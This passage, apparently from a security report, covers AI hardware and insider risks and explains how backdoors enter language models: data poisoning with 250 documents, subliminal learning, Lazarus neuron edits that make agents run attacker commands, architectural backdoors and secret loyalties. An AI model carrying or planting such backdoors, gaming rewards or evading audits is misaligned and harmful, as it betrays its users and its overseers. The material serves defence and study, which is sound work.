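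An update removes this kind of flaw, though not an implant in firmware. But the customer can't see whether the host has installed the update. A host can limit the damage by putting each customer's containers in a separate virtual machine, so an attacker who escapes the container still has to break through the hypervisor.

### The alleged Supermicro implants

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had added tiny chips to server boards made for Supermicro, an American company, at subcontractors' factories in China. The chips supposedly gave the operatives access through the management controller. According to the article, which cited 17 unnamed sources, the servers had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

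Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro hired outside investigators, who tested samples of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Joe Fitzpatrick, one of the few experts Bloomberg had named, said he had described how such an implant could work in theory and was uncomfortable that the article matched his description so closely.

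Bloomberg stood by the story. In a longer one in 2021, it said that US officials had been investigating tampering with Supermicro's products for years and had warned some companies. Supermicro denied the second story too.

An implant like this is technically possible. In December 2018 the researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small device that altered a Supermicro controller's firmware as the controller read it from memory. But Bloomberg's claim was about thousands of real servers at capable companies, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board. The 2018 account is probably wrong in at least its main details. An attacker would also have had little need for a special chip, because controller firmware had so many ordinary flaws.

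### Nvidia's H20 and location checks

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It also cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

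Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they have no kill switches either, and that adding them would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit.

Both sides had other interests, since China wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and Nvidia wanted to keep selling in China. Nvidia's denial is more credible than the accusation, because the discovery of a backdoor could ruin its business abroad. But outsiders can't confirm the denial by inspecting the chip, because much of its firmware is secret and it has tens of billions of transistors.

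The lawmakers' main proposal was the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 that would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. In the usual design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives a time *t* after the server sends the number, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply in 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without the key.

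Supporters can fairly say that checking a chip's location is much less intrusive than a kill switch, because it reveals only roughly where the chip is. The buyer still has to trust that the chip does nothing else with the connection, and that a later firmware update won't add a shutdown command. In December 2025 Nvidia said it was developing optional monitoring software that customers would install themselves and that could estimate a chip's location. This is easier for a buyer to accept, but a smuggler would not install it.

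Buyers face this problem even without location checks. Nvidia writes and signs its chips' firmware, so a customer who installs an update relies on Nvidia's honesty and on the security of its signing keys.

### Roots of trust and measured boot

A *hardware root of trust* is a small circuit with code and keys that are hard to change after manufacture. It checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before the machine runs it. That firmware checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. These checks can block altered firmware even if the attacker had physical access to the flash memory.

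*Measured boot* keeps a record instead of blocking anything. Before each component runs, the machine calculates its hash and adds it to a running value in a protected chip:

new value = hash(old value, hash of component)

Software can add to this value but can't set it to a number of its choice, so the final value depends on every component and their order. Someone who knows the expected value can compare it with the final one, and remote attestation lets them do this from another machine.

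As with signed packages, neither method shows that approved firmware is safe. In the EDK II case, the attacker exploits a mistake in the manufacturer's genuine firmware while it is running, so the firmware's signature and hash are both as expected. Measurements may also omit the separate firmware on the management controller or network card. The root of trust is a chip too, so its design and manufacture also have to be trusted. Outsiders can examine Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, but they can't easily confirm that a factory followed it.

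### Inspection and multiple suppliers

A host can photograph and X-ray boards, compare them with a known good board, and read the firmware directly from the memory chips. This works fairly well against counterfeits and added components. But an attacker who alters only one server in a thousand has about a 90% chance of escaping a random inspection of 100 servers.

Changes inside a chip are much harder to find. In 2023 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy took electron-microscope images of four chips and compared them with the design files. They found 37 of 40 deliberate differences, and the three they missed were all in the chip with the smallest features. Inspectors have to take a chip apart to do this and need its design files, which Nvidia's customers don't have.

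Buying from several suppliers reduces the chance that one flaw will disable or corrupt everything. An operator can also run the same model on two makers' hardware and investigate large differences. But the suppliers may be less independent than they look, since different brands use AMI's controller software and nearly all use EDK II.

Using more suppliers can increase the risk that a model's weights are stolen. If each of *k* suppliers holds a full copy of the weights and independently has a probability *p* of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If *p* is 2%, the chance is 2% with one supplier and almost 8% with four. A developer mainly worried about theft may therefore be safer with one carefully chosen supplier, while a hospital that mainly needs its chatbot to keep working has more reason to use several.

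## What insiders at the host and the developer can do, and how their access is limited

Some of the host's own staff already have powers that an intruder would gain by taking over a management controller or stealing a release token. The host needs these people to replace broken disks, install updates and find out why a server is slow. The damage they could do depends on their job.

| Role | Could copy | Could change | Could pass off as normal work |
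|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre technician | Disks and anything unencrypted on them | Parts, cables, firmware on the board | A tampered part, as a routine repair |
| Cloud administrator | The memory and disks of virtual machines, including prompts and weights | The hypervisor, network rules, the software a machine starts with | Unusual access, as maintenance |
| Support contractor | Error logs, settings, and any customer data they contain | Settings and scripts on the systems under repair | A harmful command, as part of a fix |
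| Release engineer | Source code and the credentials for publishing it | The serving software, the standing instructions, the model behind a name | A few hostile lines, in a large update |
| Training-data staff | Datasets, which may include customers' conversations | The examples a model learns from | Poisoned examples, among millions of good ones |

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, a guide for companies that run models inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), divides these powers among several parties so that no one party holds them all. The model provider encrypts the weights and decides which software may receive the key. A key-release authority checks the hardware's evidence before releasing the key. The platform operator, which employs the technicians and cloud administrators, runs the machines but should never see the key or the decrypted weights. The customer decides what data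 goes in and how long anyone keeps the logs.

Nvidia's design mainly limits the cloud administrator, who can read almost everything on an ordinary server. The administrator can still switch the machine off, but can't read its memory with the usual tools. Nvidia says the design does not stop a malicious software image from the model provider, an application that logs its own prompts, or a physical attack. A release engineer therefore keeps most of their power, and a technician with the right equipment keeps some.

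### Microsoft's digital escorts

For nearly a decade, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department, ProPublica revealed in July 2025. The systems held sensitive data just below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations.

The Defense Department lets only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents handle this data. Microsoft therefore arranged for Americans with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", to enter the commands. An engineer in China filed a ticket, and an escort picked it up and joined the engineer on a video call. The engineer briefly described the job, such as a firewall update, and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts did this hundreds of times a month.

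Many escorts could not tell what the commands did. The contractor advertised the job from $18 an hour and required a security clearance, but only preferred technical skills. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that escorts would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. But he thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and he saw no extra threat from staff in other countries. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president, said that training and audit logs kept the remaining risk minimal.

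Nobody has shown that any of the engineers attacked the systems. But the arrangement was weak because the person responsible for stopping a bad command usually knew less than the person who wrote it. Chinese staff would also have found it hard to refuse a request from their country's security services.

ProPublica's reporting revealed the practice, not an alarm or audit. Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts, but a security plan that ProPublica later obtained did not mention foreign engineers. After the first report, Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the Defense Department's cloud. In September the department banned all its cloud suppliers from using China-based staff on its systems and required them to keep a record of maintenance by other foreign engineers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following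 a ProPublica investigation* (2025). Microsoft declined to tell ProPublica whether it would keep using escorts. The new rules remove the most obvious risk and improve the records, but an escort who lacks the skill to understand engineers' scripts still can't check the work of foreign engineers outside China.

### The change to Grok's instructions

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the standing instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X, which required no training or new weights. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, video games or the streaming service HBO.

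Users noticed within hours. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show and got the same kind of answer, according to the news site Cheddar. Because the replies were nearly identical, she concluded that someone had written the response into the system and made it appear far more often than intended. A more careful edit, limited to questions about South African politics, might have lasted much longer.

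xAI explained itself almost two days after the change. It said that the "unauthorized modification" broke its internal policies, but did not name the person responsible. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes.

xAI had a similar problem in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, add checks to stop employees from skipping review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Outsiders can criticise published instructions,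 but publication alone doesn't let them confirm that the live service uses the same text.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him legitimate access to confidential designs for its AI supercomputers. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of these designs to a personal account, according to trial evidence described in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered Google's own AI chips, network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. During the same period, he was negotiating a senior job at one Chinese company and founding another.

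Google logged its employees' file transfers and ran software to detect confidential data leaving its network. The indictment alleged that Ding avoided detection by copying text into the Notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* adds that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China.

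Google became suspicious only in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports that he told an investigator he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted his copies. He resigned on 26 December. Google then learned that he had presented his own company at an investor conference in Beijing. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* reports that Google's security staff checked surveillance footage and found the colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days that month. In January the FBI found the stolen files in Ding's online storage. In its statement to TechTarget, Google did not explain how Ding had evaded its software or mention any new controls.

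A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing. The US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

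### Malice, coercion, carelessness and stolen accounts

Ding acted deliberately and for his own benefit, but an insider can do as much harm without wanting to. The American research institute RAND (2024) listed extortion, bribery and getting a spy hired among the ways attackers might steal model weights. An engineer whose family has been threatened may have an excellent record, so a background check at hiring would find nothing. A confidential way to ask the employer for help would probably do more good.

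Carelessness and stolen accounts involve no disloyalty, so vetting and the threat of prison do little to prevent them. The LiteLLM staff who identified a leaked key and then forgot to revoke it meant no harm, and the engineers whose tokens the attacker later used may have noticed nothing. Limits on what each account can do help against all four problems, because they work whatever the reason for the misuse.

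AI agents with staff-level permissions raise the same problem. An agent that can read logs or deploy software may make a mistake, follow an attacker's hidden instructions or pursue a goal nobody intended. Together AI's coding agent, for example, exposed customers' prompts by publishing an access token. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI developers, counts misaligned and compromised models as insiders but does not yet include controls specifically for misaligned ones.

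### One harmful update under six controls

Suppose an inference provider runs a hospital's fine-tuned model, and one of the provider's engineers wants to install an update to the serving software. The update fixes a crash, but the engineer has also added a few lines that send the model's weights and the patients' prompts to an outside server.

Under *two-person approval*, the system won't accept the update until a second engineer has reviewed it. A competent reviewer with enough time may well notice the extra lines, but one who is busy, or who understands as little as many of the digital escorts did, will probably miss them.

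The method also fails if the reviewer is an accomplice, so it matters who chooses the reviewer. Suppose there are 50 possible reviewers and each independently has a 1% chance of being willing to help the engineer. If the system picks one at random, the chance of getting an accomplice is 1%. If the engineer chooses and knows whom to ask, the chance rises to almost 40%, the probability that at least one of the 50 is willing. That figure is an upper limit, because corrupt employees can't easily identify one another.

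The October attack on LiteLLM showed that an attacker who has stolen two accounts doesn't need an accomplice. Many companies also let one engineer make a change alone during an outage and review it afterwards, so a malicious engineer could wait for an outage or cause one.

*Temporary access* means that the engineer normally can't reach the hospital's servers. They request access for a particular task, and the system withdraws it after, say, two hours. This protects well against stolen passwords, which are useless outside those hours unless the thief can also get a new request approved. But the engineer needs only a few minutes to install the update, and the added code will keep running after the access expires. Hosts also tend to keep a "break-glass" account with permanent access in case the access system fails, and anyone who obtains its password can ignore the time limits.

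The provider might also ask the hospital for *customer approval* before its staff touch the hospital's systems. The hospital then learns that someone wants access and can ask why. But the stated reason, fixing a crash, is true, and the hospital knows less about the serving software than the provider does. A routine update to every customer's servers may not trigger a request, and hosts usually make exceptions for major outages and court orders. The name of a control can also be misleading. The "Lockbox" review that Microsoft described to ProPublica for its escort system relied on approval by a Microsoft employee rather than the customer.

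A *tamper-evident log* makes it hard to erase the record of the installation unnoticed. It chains hashes together as measured boot does, so if the engineer deletes or edits an entry, every later hash stops matching. Somebody outside the provider has to keep a copy of a recent hash, because otherwise an administrator could change an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain. The log also can't record an action that was never sent to it, so an accomplice who runs the logging system could switch it off first and blame the gap on the outage. Even a complete log would show only that the engineer installed a new version, so someone would still have to find out what that version does.

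With *separation of duties*, the person who writes the update can't also deploy it or release the key to the weights. Nvidia's division of roles is a strong version. The altered software would have a different hash from the approved version, so it would not receive the key until the key-release authority approved it. If that authority belongs to a different organisation, the engineer must find an accomplice there or deceive its staff. But an authority that automatically approves each new release adds no real protection. A small start-up may have one person doing several of these jobs, or an owner's account that can change every rule, as LiteLLM did.

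A *narrow interface* limits what can leave the system that holds the weights. Most staff and programs need to send prompts to a model, not to read the file, so RAND recommends interfaces that make the weights hard to copy. One simple method is to restrict the speed of the outgoing connection. Copying a model of *S* bytes over a connection of *b* bits per second takes

*t* = 8*S*/*b*

Copying a two-terabyte model out of the host's network would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but 185 days at one megabit per second. At the slower rate, an engineer's code for copying the weights would probably attract attention long before it finished. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced early limits on outbound bandwidth, along with two-person approval for access to weights.

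The limit protects small models much less, since a 20-gigabyte file would get through in under two days, and it hardly protects prompts, which are tiny. Developers also sometimes have to move a large model, which requires an exception to the limit. Thiergart and colleagues would require staff to carry such a model on encrypted disks, but two colluding employees with the disks and the keys could steal it.

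An operator can't inspect most of these controls, but it can ask the host how often staff used an emergency exception in the past year and who reviewed each case afterwards. A host that can't answer probably has little control over its exceptions.

### RAND's security levels and how far developers have got

RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, gave developers and governments a common scale for describing how well a company protects its weights. It defines five security levels by the attackers each one should withstand.

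| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who attack whatever looks easy |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and drew up a list of 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. The experts helped rate each method from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each class of attacker. RAND then generally assigned a defence to the lowest level at which attackers scored above 1 for the method it was meant to stop. The experts disagreed widely about bribery, extortion and other methods of recruiting people, but agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

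The scale covers only the theft of weights. A company could reach a high level and still let an employee rewrite its chatbot's instructions, as happened with Grok. Restrictions on the weights would not have stopped Ding either, because he took designs. In a later report, RAND set out five similar levels for protecting the ideas behind AI systems. It considers ideas much harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

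Outsiders can't easily tell which level of RAND's scale a developer has reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that this is not publicly stated anywhere. The best public evidence is what developers say about the attackers they plan for. Anthropic's stricter protections of May 2025 were aimed mainly at attackers who don't work for states, and the company excluded sophisticated insiders from their scope, meaning staff who could access the systems that process the weights. That is short of a full SL3, though Anthropic may have improved since.

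SL5 is further away. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for a task force that wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They consulted security staff from several of these companies, including OpenAI's security chief. The draft plans for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for several years with up to $1 billion. It sorts employees into five tiers by what they can access, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher tier. Only employees in the top tier could enter the most sensitive rooms unescorted, and they would have to work in pairs.

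Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet people well enough without a government's help. They also say that today's AI chips lack some of the necessary security features, which take years to develop. Their draft is mainly meant for a company close to fully automating AI research, and OpenAI expected to have automated researchers by 2028, so the models that most need this protection could exist before the protection is ready.

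A developer that met the draft standard still could not give a public API the same protection, because the draft requires a network with no outside connections. Such a network suits research and internal use, but a model that answers customers over the internet has to run on other machines. A developer that rents those machines also depends on how well the host controls its staff.

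## How a backdoor is put into a model's weights

An insider who can reach a model's weights can change them as well as steal them. Unlike the malicious pickle files described earlier, a backdoor in the weights needs no program code that a scanner could find. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares the hidden behaviour to a learned instruction to do what the attacker chose when a particular phrase appears.

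Attackers can also plant a backdoor through the training data or the *architecture*, the plan of calculations that uses the weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) treats these as separate routes because they need different access and different defences.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the main training run | A way to publish text that the developer will collect | Anyone who can edit public web pages or code, and dataset publishers |
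| Data for fine-tuning | A way to add examples | The developer's data staff and contractors, and sometimes users whose sessions become training data |
| Finished weights | Permission to change the model file before a host loads it | Staff at the developer or host, anyone who republishes the model, and intruders in their accounts |
| Architecture | Control of the model's design, or of the tools that convert it for use | The model's publisher, and authors of conversion and serving software |

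A business that only calls a model through an API can't normally edit the model's weights. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), a study of weight editing, does not assume that an attacker could edit weights through a public interface. A customer can upload poisoned examples to a fine-tuning service, but this normally changes only that customer's version of the model.

### What the attacker is trying to achieve

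For an input *x*, a language model gives each possible next token *t* a probability, *M*(*t* | *x*). Call the altered model *M*′. The attacker wants *M*′ to meet two conditions:

1. On ordinary inputs, it behaves almost exactly like the original: the average of *D*(*M*, *M*′) is at most *ε*.
2. On inputs that contain the trigger, it produces an output from the attacker's chosen set *A* with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

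Both *ε* and *δ* should be close to zero. *D* measures how far apart the two models' predictions are. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all tokens *t* of *M*(*t* | *x*) × log(*M*(*t* | *x*) / *M*′(*t* | *x*)). It is zero when the predictions are identical.

A small *ε* isn't enough to keep the backdoor secret. If a model produced the attacker's command once in every ten thousand ordinary requests, its average behaviour would hardly change, but a busy service would soon expose it. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures *leakage*, the share of trigger-free sessions in which the command still appears.

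### How 250 documents can poison a model

Earlier studies of poisoned training data assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an unrealistic amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

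Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase, and then several hundred random tokens. The goal was a model that wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish.

With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, it worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the standard training runs used about 20 tokens per weight. For a model with *W* weights, the poisoned share was therefore

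250 × 1,680 / (20*W*)

Poisoned text makes up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned text to learn the behaviour, however much clean text comes in between.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The team taught Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They got similar results with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public fine-tuning API. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens another model's inputs or outputs.

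Anyone can publish 250 web pages, but getting them into a particular training run is harder. Developers filter what they collect, and a filter for garbled text might well have removed these documents. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and the study didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

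Other work suggests that some backdoors survive further training. According to Microsoft, Anthropic found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors its researchers had planted. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which poisoned data in the main training run gave agents a backdoor that ran commands, even after later training on clean data. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same danger from poisoned datasets and model files that companies use after the main training run.

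### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean examples can strengthen the effect of poisoned ones rather than weaken it.

One of their experiments used *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even when the outputs are unrelated to it. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists, and the copy never answered ordinary questions in German.

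Next, they added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users. The new student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps didn't have this effect. Removing Michael's name from the poisoned prompts also eliminated it.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. Suppose that the tendency to answer in German is

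*a* × (the task is a number list) + *b* × (the prompt mentions Michael)

Every poisoned example combines a number task with Michael's name, so training on them fixes only the sum of *a*, the effect of the task, and *b*, the effect of the name. Training tends to put most of the effect into *a*, which does nothing when the student later gets an ordinary question. In the clean lists, number tasks don't normally go with German, so training on those lists pushes *a* towards zero and *b* has to account for the poisoned examples. Michael's name then works as a trigger on any question.

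The effect also appeared without subliminal learning. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of *reward hacking*, where a model games the grading of a task instead of doing the task well. The standing instructions in these examples openly asked for reward hacking. When the model later received those instructions, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned, about the same as before fine-tuning. With a mixture of 80% clean examples, the figure rose to 15.7% under those instructions but didn't rise under ordinary ones.

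These were small models, and clean data isn't always necessary. In one run, another model, Gemma-3-4b, learned the German backdoor from 100,000 poisoned lists alone. But the result means that a company could buy a dataset, train a test model on it and find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by mixing the same dataset with its own data.

### Harmful data that passes a filter

Reading the examples may not help either. Researchers from Anthropic and other institutions found that a teacher model can pass on misalignment to a student model through data that looks completely harmless, an effect called subliminal learning. This worked only when both models came from the same base model, which limits what an outsider could do, but an attacker who targets a model with published weights can easily meet that condition.

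A later attack, Phantom Transfer, worked across different model families. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that Draganov and colleagues told a Gemma model to love the United Kingdom, had it answer general questions, and removed every explicit reference to the country from its answers. Other models fine-tuned on those answers, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still became more favourable to the UK. A model acting as a filter failed to stop this even when the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. The effect was mild, however, since naming the UK as a favourite country is much less serious than secretly working for its government.

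### Editing a handful of neurons

An attacker who can change the finished weights doesn't need to poison training data. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, so that it stated a chosen falsehood, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model performed normally on standard tests.

Zeng and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, showed in November 2026 that a small edit can also take over an agent. Their method, Lazarus, changes neurons in the model's last feed-forward layer, one of the final steps before it chooses a token. The layer's output is

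*a*₁(*h*)*v*₁ + *a*₂(*h*)*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ(*h*)*v*ₙ

where *h* represents the text so far, *a*ᵢ(*h*) is how strongly neuron *i* responds to it, and *v*ᵢ is what that neuron adds to the calculation. Some neurons have almost no effect on ordinary text, so changing them does little to the model's normal behaviour. Lazarus reprograms each of several such neurons to respond only after the trigger, and then to push the model towards one particular token. Together they spell out a command.

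A command therefore takes about one neuron per token, but a short command can download and run a program of any length. An agent with access to files, passwords and the internet would run that program with its own permissions.

The team tested Lazarus on three open models. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, they edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the layer, using 23 recorded sessions to fit the changes. The edited model wrote the command at least 98.8% of the time when the trigger was present, and never in test sessions without it. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, editing six neurons gave a success rate of 51% with 23 sessions and 83.7% with 2,393.

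These figures measure how often the model wrote a harmless test command, mostly on recorded sessions, rather than how often a complete attack succeeded. *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes one fuller demonstration. A Nemotron model with ten edited neurons was repairing a web server and worked normally for three turns. When the server returned a connection error, the model wrote a command that downloaded a script and ran it with full administrator rights inside the test container.

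A command also has to match the format that an agent's software expects. When the team tested one edit on an agent format it hadn't been fitted to, the model produced the exact action only 40% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which software the victim uses would therefore find the attack harder.

The edit somewhat reduced ordinary performance. Qwen's score on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents' work at a command line, fell from 46.6% to 42.1%. A host that had the original model's score might notice the drop, but could attribute it to compression or a change of settings.

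Lazarus needs far less computing power than training a model. An AI agent, Claude Code, came up with its central idea in February 2026. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) examines how language models can implant backdoors themselves. One model gets a written description of the backdoor and a few labelled film or business reviews, and must edit another model's weights without fine-tuning. The edited model should label a positive review negative only when a particular symbol appears alone in exactly the right place. As models get better at this, an insider will need less expertise to implant a backdoor.

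Comparing hashes would catch an edit to an official model file, but many people download altered versions on purpose. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) found more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has edited out their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. These models should all differ from the original, so a different hash doesn't reveal whether the uploader also added a backdoor.

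### Backdoors in the architecture

An attacker can also add a branch to the model's calculations that does nothing until it detects the trigger, then overrides the normal result. Because this architectural backdoor is part of the model's structure, retraining may not remove it. Langford and colleagues erased all the weights of image-recognition models and retrained them on clean data, according to Childress and colleagues. The architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary backdoor in the weights worked less than 2% of the time.

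People may overlook the extra branch even if they can read the design. In a user study by the same team, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed one. The attacker may not need to change the published design, because a compromised compiler or export tool can insert the branch when a host converts the model to run on its chips.

Küchler and colleagues demonstrated a backdoor in a model's architecture that moves information between different customers' requests in the same batch, letting one customer receive or change another's answer. This is especially relevant to hosted services, where the host would normally expect the model to keep the requests apart.

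A host that takes only the weights from a publisher and runs them with its own trusted architecture code avoids a malicious branch in the publisher's code. It must still trust whoever wrote its serving software and compiler.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments used models much smaller than the ones behind leading AI services. The largest in the 250-document study had 13 billion weights, and the largest that Zeng and colleagues edited had 31 billion. The tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 used commercial models, but the researchers fine-tuned their own versions and didn't alter the service other customers used.

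The clearest reported case of poisoning in a released model involves DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, which DeepSeek used as training data. Users could then exploit this to get past the model's safety rules. The account comes partly from Pliny, and the result was a way around refusals rather than a hidden command. Even so, it suggests that one person without inside access can influence a major model.

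The evidence for architectural backdoors in public models is weaker. The security company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings of various kinds. Some looked like architectural backdoors, but Childress and colleagues know of no public analysis showing that anyone could trigger them. Microsoft has not seen an attacker use Lazarus.

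### Hidden loyalty to a person or organisation

The backdoors described so far link a trigger to a behaviour that the attacker chose in advance. For example, a hospital's chatbot might recommend a dangerous dose whenever a message contains an odd phrase. A model with a *secret loyalty* instead favours a person or organisation that the attacker chose, in ways that the attacker did not specify. If the chatbot were secretly loyal to a drug company, it might recommend the company's products to one patient and play down their side effects to another.

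*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a range between these two. A loyalty can be active all the time or only in narrow circumstances, and the model can be limited to one fixed action or free to choose what to do. The broadest kind would be the most dangerous, but researchers have so far built only narrow ones.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned three Qwen models, the largest with 32 billion weights, to favour a particular politician. If a user held extreme views that would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even through violence. Otherwise they behaved as normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations where it should have, at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views, and at most 1% of similar conversations about a different politician.

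The training set for the loyalty had about 60,000 conversations, while a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger reached nearly 100% success with fewer than 1,000 examples. When poisoned examples were diluted to about 3% to 12.5% of the data, but the model saw them roughly as often as before, the loyalty still appeared in 55% to 65% of the relevant conversations.

People who take the threat seriously point out that a secretly loyal model could do more as governments and companies give AI more responsibility. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research organisation calls a rough note, is about attackers who use such models to seize power. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny and market pressure can deal with open favouritism, but not with a loyalty designed to escape notice.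 A model that helps train its successors could also pass its loyalty on to them.

Supporters of this view also cite xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The case shows that a deployed model can give one person's opinions special weight without its users being told, but it isn't evidence that anyone deliberately made the model loyal to him.

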